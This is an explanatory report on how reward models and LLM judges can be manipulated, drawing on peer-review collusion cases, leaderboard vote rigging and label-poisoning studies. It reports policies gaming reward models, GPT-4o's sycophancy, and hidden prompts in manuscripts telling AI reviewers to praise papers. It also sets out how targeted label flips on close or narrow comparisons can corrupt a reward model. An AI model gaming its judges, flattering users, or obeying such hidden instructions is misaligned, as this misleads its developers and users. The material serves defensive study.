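# Defending reward models and LLM judges against coordinated manipulation

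## What learned judges do in training and who can influence them

A reward model is a neural network that gives a numerical score to the output of an AI system. An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score outputs or to pick the better of two. Developers rely on both because training a chatbot takes far more grading than people could supply. Training changes the chatbot to produce answers that score higher, so a group that can manipulate the scores can also change how the chatbot behaves.

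Computer science conferences face a related problem. Large ones assign thousands of papers to thousands of reviewers, and a few have uncovered collusion rings, in which reviewers and authors secretly agree to favour each other's papers. Organisers have responded with rules about who may review which papers, and have used some of them for entire conferences. Their experience applies to AI training only to the extent that the two settings are alike.

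### From comparisons to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the standard RLHF recipe into three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Next, they collect several answers to the same prompt and ask labelers, usually paid workers, which answer is better. They then fit a reward model to these judgments, called preference labels. Finally, the model being trained, called the policy, answers a large set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Most implementations also penalize the policy more the further it drifts from its starting point, because a reward model is least reliable on text unlike its training data.

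In production, developers keep updating the preference data and the reward models, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, so a distortion in one round can shape the answers that labelers compare in the next.

Fitting a reward model requires some rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each output a score r and sets the probability that a judge prefers output A to output B at

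P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The gap is 1 and e^(−1) is about 0.37, so the probability is 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 73%. Adding ten points to both scores would not change the probability, because the formula uses only the gap.

Training reverses this process. It starts from known labels and looks for scores that make them likely. The loss for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that label, which in the example is 0.31 for A and 1.31 for B. The gradient from a label for A widens the score gap and has size 0.27, while the gradient from a label for B narrows it and has size 0.73. If the model is right to rank A higher, it therefore takes almost three true labels to offset one false label.

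In this pipeline, an LLM judge can replace the labeler, comparing two answers to a prompt to produce the preference label a reward model learns from, or it can replace the reward model and score the policy's answers directly during training. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) covers both uses by defining a judge as returning a score for one output, a comparison for two, and a ranking for more. When the judge supplies the reward itself, developers often give it a rubric. In the formula in *Grad2Reward* (2026), each criterion has a weight w, and the output earns w if the judge answers true and zero if it answers false. Rubric-guided judges were first used for evaluation and are now also used in training, a shift that *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026), a paper from Meta, takes as its starting point.

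Price is a large part of why AI labels are used in training. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while an AI label costs less than one cent. In a small experiment in *Autorubric* (2026), an LLM judge supplied the reward for 50 training steps at a total cost of about $12. As a rule of thumb, Lambert describes human labels as noisy with little bias and AI labels as biased with little noise. Bias is the bigger concern for manipulation, because noise tends to average out, while a model can learn to exploit a consistent bias during training.

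### Who can move the scores

Labelers are the most obvious people who can influence a learned judge. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that they may be inattentive, strategic or ideologically motivated, and that the platform's contracting process helps determine who they are. Developers commonly buy labels from a vendor, which recruits and manages the workforce. Lambert's example of a smaller contract costs about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks. A dishonest or careless vendor could affect the whole purchase, not just the part that one dishonest labeler handles.

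Users can also influence the scores. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a ChatGPT update that added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal. OpenAI believes that this, together with other changes, weakened the main signal that had limited flattery, and it began withdrawing the update three days after release. Nobody had organised those votes, and organised votes can do more. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) found that a few hundred examples of user feedback alone could change what a model tells everyone else.

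Whoever decides which labeler sees which output can also influence a learned judge. In *Feedback Gerrymandering*, Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026) tested how far that person could steer a learned scorer while every labeler stayed honest. They used recorded judgments of whether a chatbot's responses were safe. In one design, 104 people each judged three of 104 responses, every response got three judgments, and the gender mix of each panel stayed fixed. A collector used people's past judgments to predict who would call which responses unsafe, then assigned responses to get as many "unsafe" verdicts as possible. On one split of the data, the resulting scorer flagged 72% of new responses as unsafe, against 16% when the assignment ignored past judgments. On a second split the figures were 5% and zero, and in a larger design the estimated effect was too uncertain to exclude zero. The size of the effect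 therefore varies a great deal, but checking that everyone did their share of the work would not detect this manipulation.

The policy can also influence the reward model, because labelers compare answers that the policy wrote. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built a model whose better answers tended to contain the word "AI" and whose worse answers did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. It did not favour the keyword itself, and between answers with similar content it preferred the one without "AI" 79% of the time. The reward model still learned to favour the word, because preference labels record which answer won but not why. After reinforcement learning, the share of answers containing the word had risen from 19% to nearly 100%. The researchers deliberately planted the link between quality and keyword, so the experiment shows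 that honest labels can amplify a bias but does not estimate how often this happens by accident.

Other models can also influence a judge during training. The judge in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) learned from the median of the scores that several frontier models gave each answer. Using the median limits the effect of one model's unusual score, but still passes on any mistake that most of the models share.

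### Poisoning, misreporting and gaming

Poisoning means putting false examples or labels into training data to change what the model learns. The poisoner may be an outsider and may only want to cause damage. Strategic misreporting is narrower. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) models labelers who misreport their preferences about how the policy should behave when doing so would bring the final policy closer to what they want. The same false label can count as both, but the remedies differ. A better rule for combining labels might remove a strategic labeler's reason to lie. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) accordingly treats data collection as an incentive design problem. Against someone who wants to do harm whatever the incentives, the developer needs a method that tolerates a certain share of bad data.

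Gaming a judge means getting a higher score from it without improving what it is meant to measure, for example by making an answer longer and more confident but no more correct. This happens when the judge scores answers, and a judge can be open to it even if every label in its training set is truthful.

Inconsistency from honest labelers can look like any of the above. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent labelers from existing data that nobody had attacked, and found that the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. A detector that flags unusual labelers will therefore flag many honest ones, and a careful manipulator can hide among them.

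It also matters whether a manipulator acts alone. Conferences commonly assign three reviewers to a paper. *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments* (Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) points out that a dishonest reviewer will probably be overruled by two honest ones, but can probably prevail with one dishonest colleague. A group can also divide the work so that no member does enough to look unusual. Even so, Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that under one published RLHF method, a single strategic labeler can, in the worst case, make the learned policy almost arbitrarily bad. In their example, a labeler who disagrees with everyone else gains weight by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody, including the labeler, cares about.

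### How a conference assigns its reviewers

To match papers with people who can judge them, a conference first computes a similarity score for every pair of reviewer and paper. Part of the score comes from software that compares the submission's text with the reviewer's publications, and part comes from subject areas. The rest comes from bids, which reviewers make by reading titles and abstracts and rating how keen they are to review each paper, on a scale that might run from "not willing" to "eager".

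Bids strongly influence which reviewers are assigned to a paper. *Tradeoffs in Preventing Manipulation in Paper Bidding for Reviewer Assignment* (Jecmen, Shah and colleagues, 2022) cites figures from AAAI 2021, a large AI conference, where 77.4% of assignments went to reviewers who had bid positively on the paper. The organisers roughly estimated that 79.3% of those matches might not have happened without the bid.

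The conference then picks the assignment with the highest total similarity. Write S(r,p) for the similarity of reviewer r and paper p, and let M(r,p) be 1 if r reviews p and 0 if not. With at most k papers per reviewer and exactly ℓ reviewers per paper, the problem is the following linear program:

maximise the sum of S(r,p) × M(r,p) over all reviewers and papers, subject to

- for each reviewer r, the sum of M(r,p) over all papers is at most k
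- for each paper p, the sum of M(r,p) over all reviewers is exactly ℓ
- every M(r,p) lies between 0 and 1

The last line allows fractional reviewer assignments, but the structure of the constraints guarantees a best solution in whole numbers. An ordinary solver can therefore handle a conference with thousands of papers.

A small example shows how a reviewer can manipulate which paper they are assigned. Ana and Ben must each review one of two papers. Ana's similarity scores are 0.8 for the first paper and 0.5 for the second, and Ben's are 0.6 and 0.4. Giving Ana the first paper and Ben the second yields a total of 1.2, against 1.1 for the reverse, so Ana gets the first. But suppose Ben is a friend of the first paper's author and bids eagerly for it, raising his similarity to 0.8. The reverse assignment then totals 1.3, and Ben gets the paper. A reviewer who wants to sink a rival's paper can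 do the same.

### Laying one over the other

| Conference | AI training |
|---|---|
| Paper | Output of the policy |
| Reviewer | Labeler or LLM judge |
| Author | Whoever gains from a high score, such as a company whose product the answers recommend |
| Bid | A labeler's choice of tasks, or a user's choice of which answers to rate |
| Similarity score | A labeler's known expertise or past record |
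| Assignment under workload limits | Routing of outputs to labelers |
| Acceptance or rejection | Whether training makes such outputs more or less common |

The match is closest in the assignment row. Liu and colleagues fix each person's workload and the number of judges per item, which are nearly the same two limits as in the conference program. Their collector also maximises a sum over matched pairs, but it sums predicted verdicts instead of expertise.

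The bottom row fits worst because a corrupt review decides the outcome for one paper, while a corrupt label helps train a model that later scores outputs the labeler never saw. The label therefore has a smaller effect on any one item but affects many more items. The author's row also fits imperfectly, since there is no person to investigate if the beneficiary is the policy itself, as it may be in the loose sense that training reinforces whatever scored well.

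### Differences that decide what transfers

Labelers make more judgments per person than peer reviewers do. In the conference data that Jecmen and colleagues used for their 2022 experiments, no reviewer had more than six papers. The 2020 paper by Jecmen and colleagues dismisses fraud detection from reviewers' rating statistics because so few data points per person would mostly show noise. In one dataset in *Feedback Gerrymandering*, 104 people judged all 350 conversations, and in another, 48 people rated all 1,356 video clips. With hundreds of judgments per person, a developer can check which labelers agree with each other more often than chance would explain. Making that many judgments also gives each dishonest labeler more chances to do harm.

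A developer can also have an item judged again, since the output is stored in a database and a second opinion from an LLM judge costs less than a cent. Conferences rely on volunteers and work to a deadline, so they may have little time to replace a suspicious review. Rechecking can still delay the use of comparisons, which makes them somewhat less valuable because, as Lambert explains, preference data work best when they come from a recent version of the policy.

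A developer could also buy trusted labels by paying vetted experts to label a hidden sample, then compare everyone else's labels against theirs. At Lambert's prices, a thousand such checks would cost between $1,000 and $10,000, or more for hard material, which is small next to a $500,000 contract. Conferences have no comparable set of papers with known correct verdicts. Developers hardly have known correct answers either on questions of taste or values, where a trusted label is only the opinion of someone the developer trusts.

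Another difference favours the attacker. Three human reviewers have separate training and blind spots, but three LLM judges may be close to copies of one another, in which case a majority vote among them adds much less protection than a vote among three independent judges.

Peer review has no real counterpart to the policy's search. An author submits a handful of papers and waits months for each verdict, while a policy gets a score for every answer in training that may run for thousands or even millions of batches. Lambert describes the typical result, in which the reward model's score keeps climbing while the real quality of the answers peaks and then declines. Policies have drifted into wordy, confident answers that score well without helping anyone, and into repeating rare words that happen to trigger a quirk in the reward model. None of this requires a plan, because the training algorithm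 reinforces whatever scores well. Penalties and bans therefore don't deter a policy as they deter people who weigh the risk of being caught. Randomising the choice of judge can break up a deal between a reviewer and an author, but it doesn't reduce the reward for length if every judge in the rotation overrates long answers.

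## Recorded cases of coordinated manipulation

Most of the public evidence of people coordinating to manipulate scores comes from peer review. The evidence for AI feedback is more limited and includes paid spam, several laboratory demonstrations, a well-known prank, and one serious unplanned failure.

### Rings and bidding pacts

In 2021 the computer scientist Michael Littman, who had helped organise several large conferences, described a collusion ring in artificial intelligence and machine learning. Its members told one another the titles of their submissions, although reviewers are not supposed to know whose paper they are reading. They hid their connections from the conference and bid to review one another's papers, sometimes from duplicate accounts. Members assigned these papers wrote very positive reviews, and may also have lobbied area chairs, the senior reviewers who oversee a group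 of papers. They occasionally sent threatening emails to honest reviewers whose names they had discovered.

The conference organisers uncovered the ring and spent many hours documenting it. Littman saw no reason to doubt their conclusions, but doubted that colluders would ever face consequences without better investigative tools. The account does not explain what first made the organisers suspicious. Littman also withheld the conference's name and gave no figures, so outsiders cannot check the account or tell how many papers the ring got accepted.

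A separate case in computer architecture prompted Littman to write. In that case, a junior researcher may have taken his own life rather than continue in a possible collusion ring. Littman hoped publicity would help people get out of collusion that senior colleagues had drawn them into. These reluctant members are also potential witnesses.

Collusion rings are hard to spot partly because honest reviewing is so inconsistent that a weak paper with good reviews does not look strange. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, gave a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected almost 60%. If both committees had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, the figure would have been 75%.

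In August 2026 the organisers of AAAI-27 wrote to their community about suspected collusion at the bidding stage, before papers are assigned to reviewers. AAAI had received reports, with supporting evidence, that people might be coordinating their bids in discussions outside the conference's platform. The apparent aim was reciprocal reviewing, including 2-cycles, in which an author of paper A reviews paper B and an author of B reviews A. The organisers referred the reports to their ethics process and announced that the assignment software would no longer create 2-cycles from mutual bids. Their call for papers had already threatened penalties ranging from rejection to bans of several years.

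This evidence is weaker than Littman's. The organisers did not publish it, had not finished reviewing it, and wrote only that the discussions "may be attempting" to coordinate bids. They also acknowledged that 2-cycles can arise naturally, which could easily happen when two specialists in a narrow field are the obvious reviewers for each other's work. A 2-cycle is therefore weak evidence of collusion without proof of the agreement behind it, which people made where the conference could not see. But the organisers heard about the problem early enough to change the rules before the main assignment runs.

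### The ICLR 2026 identity leak

The best-documented case began with a bug in OpenReview, a platform many computer science conferences use to manage their reviews. On 27 November 2025 the organisers of ICLR 2026, a major machine learning conference, learned that the bug exposed the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs. OpenReview fixed it in about an hour, but according to ICLR, people had already copied the details of more than 10,000 of its papers, 45% of the conference, and circulated them online. The next morning the organisers found public comments on 600 papers that identified the papers' reviewers.

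ICLR quickly heard of attempted collusion between authors and reviewers. Its investigation also found that third parties had harassed and intimidated reviewers and offered several of them bribes. Some people may have known about the bug since 11 November. Any score a reviewer had changed during the discussion period was therefore suspect.

The organisers considered starting again with new reviewers but decided that the extra work would be unreasonable and would disrupt other conferences. Instead, they froze the discussions, restored every review and score to its state before the discussion period, and gave each paper a new area chair so that nobody would know whom to pressure. These steps took about a day and a half. The new chairs then read the original reviews and the interrupted discussions, and judged how each case would have ended if the process had run normally.

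Restoring the old scores also erased honest changes by reviewers who had found an author's reply persuasive. The new chairs had to use their own judgment to make up for this loss. The organisers gave them more time and grouped them in threes so that they could consult one another on difficult papers.

According to ICLR's later retrospective, the organisers banned members of the ICLR community who had taken part in collusion, threats or harassment, and rejected their submissions. Many of the cases, however, originated with people outside that community, and a conference can do little to penalise someone who does not submit papers to it.

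The leak and the response are not in doubt, but the amount of successful manipulation is less certain because the organisers did not publish a count of bribes or of scores that changed under pressure. They found that acceptances followed reviewers' opinions much as in earlier years, and took this as a sign that the remedy had worked. However, the conference made 13,763 decisions, so this comparison could easily miss a few dozen corrupt ones.

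The same bug did much less damage at ACL Rolling Review (ARR), which runs peer review for conferences on language technology, because almost all of its reviewers had finished when the leak happened. According to the *Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage* (2025), only a small number of very late reviews could have been improperly influenced. ICML, another large machine learning conference, doubled its donation to OpenReview to help pay for more staff and more thorough security audits.

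### Hidden text addressed to AI reviewers

Some reviewers now ask a language model to write their reviews, which lets authors influence a review without contacting anyone. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported finding instructions to AI tools, hidden from human readers, in 17 preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. According to Academica's *Researchers embedded AI prompts in preprints to secure favourable reviews*, most of the preprints were in computer science, and their authors came from 14 universities in eight countries. The instructions were to review the paper favourably or to leave out its weaknesses.

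Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, counted 18 manuscripts containing hidden instructions to AI reviewers and identified four types of instruction. The simplest only demanded a positive review, while the most elaborate gave the AI a detailed framework for evaluating the paper. One author planned to withdraw the manuscript. Another defended the hidden text as a legitimate test of whether reviewers were following the rules.

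An instruction that asks for praise is hard to defend as a way to catch reviewers who use AI. A neutral instruction would catch them too, and it would not improve the paper's chances of acceptance if nobody investigated.

Anyone with the files could confirm that they contained instructions to AI reviewers, so the evidence that the text was there is very strong. Academica's summary cites a caution from the journal *Nature* that it remains unclear how often AI reviewers act on such instructions. There is also no evidence that researchers on different papers worked together, and they may simply have copied a trick.

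One author who hides text in a paper might achieve what would otherwise take a group. If two of the paper's three reviewers rely on the same vulnerable model, the hidden text could influence both. LLM judges used in training are similarly exposed because they read text that the policy wrote.

### Fraud among paid labelers

In the available evidence, dishonest labelers cheated to get paid, with no sign that they wanted to change how a model behaves. Scale AI, a large supplier of human-made training data, finds many of its workers through the platforms Remotasks and Outlier. Futurism, citing internal documents obtained by the magazine *Inc.*, described a Scale programme that was supposed to use experts to train Google's AI systems. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors submitted large amounts of gibberish, false information and GPT-generated reasoning to the programme, and in many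 cases they were still paid.

These reports concern written material, so they do not establish that false preference labels reached a reward model. But if workers can get paid for gibberish, a reviewer is unlikely to notice a dishonest choice between two reasonable answers.

It can also be unclear who is doing the work. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI training work. One advertisement included a screenshot of an Outlier account's dashboard. Someone who bought several accounts could judge the same item several times while appearing to be several independent people. The market's existence is not evidence that anyone has used it to steer a model.

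### Votes on public leaderboards

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, ranks AI models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to public votes. To vote, a user enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models, and picks the better one. Developers benefit from the publicity of a high rank, but people with no connection to a developer may also have money at stake. Data from Struct show that 12,396 traders took part in a prediction market on whether a Google model would lead the Arena ranking at the end of 2025. The market's trading volume was about $6 million.

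In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024), researchers showed that manipulation is possible in principle. On 13 October 2024, they sent 100 automated queries to the live Arena site and got past its bot checks. They measured the effect of dishonest votes separately, by altering part of an existing set of 55,000 recorded preferences.

Castle, a security vendor, cites two other simulations. In one, a few hundred extra votes improved a model's rank, and in the other, about a thousand were enough to manipulate a poorly protected leaderboard. The researchers who ran the second simulation later worked with Arena on defences, including login requirements and limits on how quickly people can vote. Manipulating the ranking is therefore probably harder today, but how much harder is unknown.

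A small number of coordinated votes can shift a model's win rate when the model has few votes overall. Suppose a new model has won 500 of its first 1,000 votes. Another 100 votes, all in its favour, would raise its win rate from 50% to about 54.5%. If it had won 5,000 of 10,000 votes, the same 100 would raise the rate only to about 50.5%. Arena waits for at least 1,000 votes, and usually more, before it lists a model.

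Evidence of manipulation outside the laboratory is much weaker. An anonymous forum user claimed to have influenced Arena's ranking to win bets, and other users estimated the profit at $10,000 to $15,000. Arena's operators replied that they had protections against such voting, but the public exchange did not establish whether they had blocked these votes. From late April to 26 October 2026, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists corrections for two voting biases, including a tendency to favour the answer on the left, but no removal of manipulated votes. Arena could, however, filter votes routinely without announcing it.

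Castle also describes a case from the music industry in which detection succeeded but came too late. In June 2026 a song briefly reached the top of Spotify's daily US chart. Spotify later removed more than 500,000 artificial streams and moved the song down to fourth place, but the prediction market Kalshi had already settled a bet on the song using the original chart. There is no public proof that anyone who placed a bet was behind the streams.

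Delay in removing false votes could matter in AI training too, because votes on models now help to train learned judges. Arena trains reward models on its users' preferences and uses such models for automatic evaluation. One of them, for images, was trained on more than 3 million pairs. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* explains that Arena also gives developers conversation data from tests of their unreleased models to help them improve those models. Deleting a false vote corrects the leaderboard the next time Arena calculates it, but a reward model already trained on that vote needs retraining.

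### Tay, and a failure without a plot

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, an experimental chatbot that people could talk to on Twitter and two messaging services. In less than a day, Tay was posting racist, antisemitic and misogynistic messages (CNN, 2016). Some users had found that it would repeat whatever they told it to, and others tricked it into agreeing with hateful statements. Microsoft called this a "coordinated attack", and an account in the AI Incident Database attributes it to users of 4chan, an anonymous online forum. Microsoft took Tay offline and apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016).

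People organised to make Tay misbehave, but it is less clear how far they changed what it had learned. Repeating a sentence on request requires no learning. The AI Incident Database account offers better evidence of a lasting change: Tay mentioned Hitler when a user had asked only whether a comedian was an atheist. Tay seems to have picked this up from hostile users, though one answer is not enough to establish that. These accounts describe a bot that learned from conversations, so Tay is a poor guide to how an attack on a reward model would work.

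In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that added ChatGPT users' votes to the reward signal, though no one had coordinated the votes. Besides flattering people, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback. Hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT each week, and if many users independently reward agreement, their votes can push a model in one direction much as an organised campaign would.

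According to OpenAI's fuller explanation, the standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. A small share of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

The user trial was weak in one respect because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, the same kind of feedback that had helped to distort the model. A model that has learned to win approval through flattery will probably do well on a test that measures approval. A model trained on misleading votes from an organised group would probably also do well if the real users in the trial happened to like the result.

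OpenAI spent the weekend after the release monitoring how people used the update. Late on Sunday it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the harm, and the next day it began fully withdrawing the update, which took about 24 hours. It also promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to block launches over concerns about behaviour even when other measurements looked good.

The votes' share of the damage is uncertain because the same update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of user feedback.

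### What the cases have in common

None of these incidents is a documented case of a coordinated group poisoning a deployed AI system's reward model. This is only weak evidence that no such attack has happened, because preference data usually stay inside the developer or its vendor. Outsiders are therefore unlikely to discover an attack, and a developer that found one might not disclose it.

| Case | Who stood to gain | Channel | What exposed it |
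|---|---|---|---|
| Ring described by Littman | Authors in the ring | Bids and reviews | An investigation by the conference's organisers |
| Suspected AAAI-27 pacts | Authors who traded bids | Bids | Reports to the organisers |
| Pressure after the ICLR leak | Authors who wanted better scores; the outsiders' motives are unclear | Direct contact with reviewers | Reports to the organisers and their investigation |
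| Hidden text | The manuscripts' authors | Text that an AI reviewer would read | Journalists who examined the files |
| Spam at Scale AI | Workers who got paid for it | Written training data | Internal documents that reached the press |
| Tay | Users who enjoyed the disruption | Conversations with the bot | Tay's public posts |
| GPT-4o update | Nobody had planned to gain | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, among other changes | Monitoring after release |

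Some of the people who gained from manipulation had no obvious stake in the system. A conference can check whether a reviewer has worked with an author, but a similar check would not identify a stranger offering bribes or a leaderboard voter who had placed a bet.

Most of these cases appear to have first come to light through witnesses, documents that reached journalists, or text that anyone could read, rather than through unusual scores. The public record therefore probably overrepresents manipulation that leaves witnesses or readable traces. If a group of labelers secretly agreed to manipulate their preference labels, there would be no wording in the labels to examine. The main evidence would be a pattern across many choices, in data that outsiders rarely see.

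## How much false preference data it takes to change a reward model

The percentage of false labels needed to make a reward model fail depends mostly on how strongly honest labelers agree and on which comparisons are falsely labeled. It also depends on what counts as failure, since weakening a model's scores takes a different amount of false data than reversing one preference.

### A small coalition on a narrow topic

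Suppose honest labelers prefer answer A to answer B 70% of the time, and a coalition always picks B. If the coalition supplies a share e of the labels, A wins 0.7 × (1 − e) of the comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model scores A higher as long as A wins more than half, so the learned preference flips when e passes the solution of

0.7 × (1 − e) = 0.5

which is about 29%. For every 100 honest labels the coalition has to add 40, which brings B's total from 30 up to A's 70. Someone who can alter existing labels needs only half as many. Changing 20 of the 100 from A to B also produces a tie, because each change takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other.

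| Honest labelers who prefer A | Coalition's share of labels at the tie | Share of honest labels to change from A to B instead |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 9% | 5% |
| 60% | 17% | 10% |
| 70% | 29% | 20% |
| 90% | 44% | 40% |

Close questions are therefore much easier to flip than clear ones, and preference data contain many of them. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports that noisy labels are common in public preference datasets, whatever their source, and that complex or ambiguous prompts lead to more disagreement.

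Suppose the coalition supplies only 2% of all labels. If those labels are spread evenly across the dataset, A's share drops from 70% to 68.6%, and A is still preferred. But if members can choose what they label, they can all work on one topic. In a dataset of 100,000 labels, the coalition has 2,000. On a topic with 5,000 honest labels, it would supply 2,000 of 7,000, or 29%. The coalition could therefore flip a 70–30 preference on any topic that makes up less than about 7% of the data, which is one reason to limit labelers' choice of tasks.

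Concentration can matter even when every label is honest, as Liu and colleagues showed by choosing who judged which item.

The arithmetic is only a rough guide to a real reward model. It assumes the model learns the topic in isolation, but a neural network uses the same parameters for every topic. Honest labels on related questions may therefore weaken the effect of the false labels, which may in turn distort the model's scores on those questions. Developers also often collect only one label per pair. The 70% then describes many similar comparisons, and no single pair has a set of votes to inspect.

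### What random swaps do

Random errors affect labels favoring either answer, so they mostly weaken a preference without reversing it. If a random share s of the labels in the example is swapped, A wins 0.7 × (1 − s) + 0.3 × s of the comparisons, which stays above one half until s reaches 50%. The gap between the two scores shrinks much sooner. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that gap is the logarithm of the ratio of A's wins to B's, which is 0.85 with clean labels. Swapping 24% of the labels halves the gap, although A still wins 60% of the comparisons.

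Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, found a similar pattern in trained reward models. Wu made five versions of a public Anthropic dataset of 160,800 pairs of chatbot responses, with the preferred and rejected responses swapped in 0, 10, 20, 30 and 50% of the pairs. Wu then trained two kinds of reward model on each version, DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion). Wu repeated the training several times and tested every model on the same 8,552 unaltered pairs.

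The main measure was the reward margin, the average amount by which a model scores the preferred response above the rejected one. It fell to half its uncorrupted value at about 16% corruption for the smaller model and 33% for the larger. Size may explain the difference, but the models also differ in design, and two models are too few to separate the effects of size and design.

Developers more commonly check pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs that the model ranks the way the labelers did. It barely changed at lower levels of corruption. In the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points at 10% corruption, 2.5 at 20% and 4.5 at 30%. It dropped to the level of guessing, a fall of 17.4 points, only at 50% corruption, where the labels carry no information.

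At 10% corruption, the smaller model ranked 11% of the test pairs differently from the model trained on clean labels. Its accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, because nearly as many rankings changed towards the labelers' choice as away from it. A developer would probably attribute such a small drop to chance. Statistical comparisons with clean models did detect the corruption, even at 10% when Wu compared several training runs, but a developer who doubts the data may have no clean model to compare against.

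The corrupted models' scores also depended more on response length. The correlation between length and score rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 at 30% corruption. At 50%, where the labels gave the model nothing useful to learn, the scores were bunched close together but still tended to rise with length, with a rank correlation of 0.39. Training a policy on those scores would have rewarded longer answers.

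Wu had corrupted models pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, but did not train a policy. A model trained on clean labels then scored the chosen responses. The benefit of picking shrank as corruption rose, and at 50% corruption the chosen responses were no better than random ones. Every corrupted model still gave its chosen response a higher score when it had more responses to pick from. That would happen even with meaningless scores, because the highest of 64 numbers tends to be higher than the highest of two.

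These thresholds apply to small models, and Wu notes that production reward models typically have at least 7 billion parameters. The swaps also came on top of errors already in the dataset, which Wu puts at 10 to 15%, so the total share of bad data at the halfway point was higher than 16% or 33%.

Percentages from different studies are also hard to compare because studies corrupt labels in different ways. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced labels with random ones instead of swapping them. When there are two options, a random label is right half the time, so randomizing 50% of labels is roughly equivalent to swapping 25%. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the paper's model scored 0.804 with a quarter of the labels random, still scored 0.757 with half random, and fell to 0.532 with all of them random.

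More data can help against random error. In a simulation in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of 300,000 labels differed from what a noiseless judge would have chosen. The scaling trend for noiseless labels still held, and the paper suggests that noisy labels require more samples before the errors average out. A coalition's labels all lean the same way, so their effect doesn't average out if the coalition's share of the labels stays constant as the dataset grows.

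Asking labelers to check their own records may not reveal swapped labels either. In a separate experiment, Wu had 50 people compare chatbot responses and then justify some of their choices. In 200 cases, the page showed them the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They noticed only 9% of the time, though they might have noticed more often if they had seen both responses again.

### When someone chooses which labels to corrupt

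Wu also kept the corruption rate at 30% and varied which pairs were swapped. Swapping the pairs with the widest margins left most of the reward signal intact in both models, while swapping those with the narrowest margins nearly destroyed it. In the smaller model, the narrow-margin swaps changed the ranking of 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% for wide-margin swaps and 20% for random ones. Wu's explanation is that reward models learn a disproportionate amount from close calls.

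Changing a much smaller share of labels can damage one ability and leave others nearly intact if the changes are targeted. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) report in *SAFER* that targeted changes to 0.5% of labels cut a small reward model's safety score from 92.3 to 83.1 and barely affected its chat score. Changing the same share at random did not lower the safety score. A developer who relied on one overall quality score could easily miss the drop in safety.

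### Why theory seems to ask for so much more

Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) studied this question mathematically in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*. Their attacker wants the trained policy to be close to a chosen target policy. The attacker can add false comparisons to an honest dataset but cannot alter or remove the honest ones, knows the whole training set-up, and can write pairs of answers with any features the attack requires.

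For RLHF with the usual penalty on drifting from the starting model, they prove that the attacker can succeed with no more than about

(λ‖ω‖² + 2N‖ω‖) / 0.28

false comparisons when each answer is a single step. N is the number of honest comparisons, ω is the list of parameters of a reward function that would produce the target policy, ‖ω‖ is its length as a vector, and λ controls a penalty on large parameters. If ‖ω‖ is 1 and λ is small, this comes to roughly seven false comparisons for every honest one. A developer with 100,000 honest comparisons might read that as protection against anyone who can't supply 700,000 more.

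But the formula is an upper bound, so this many false comparisons are enough and may be far more than the attacker needs. If the honest data already favour the target policy, the attacker may need none. The paper's only lower bound applies to direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the policy on preference labels without a separate reward model. That bound subtracts the number of honest comparisons, so with a large honest dataset it can be negative and therefore uninformative.

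The attacker's goal also differs between the theory and the experiments. Nika and colleagues' attacker has to control the policy's behaviour as a whole, while the attacker in *SAFER* only had to lower performance on one kind of question. Altering existing labels also takes fewer changes than adding new ones, 20 rather than 40 in the worked example. For this reason, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, consider label flipping a practical threat. Nika and colleagues leave it to future work. Their proofs also assume that rewards or policies depend linearly on an answer's features, which need not be true of a large neural network.

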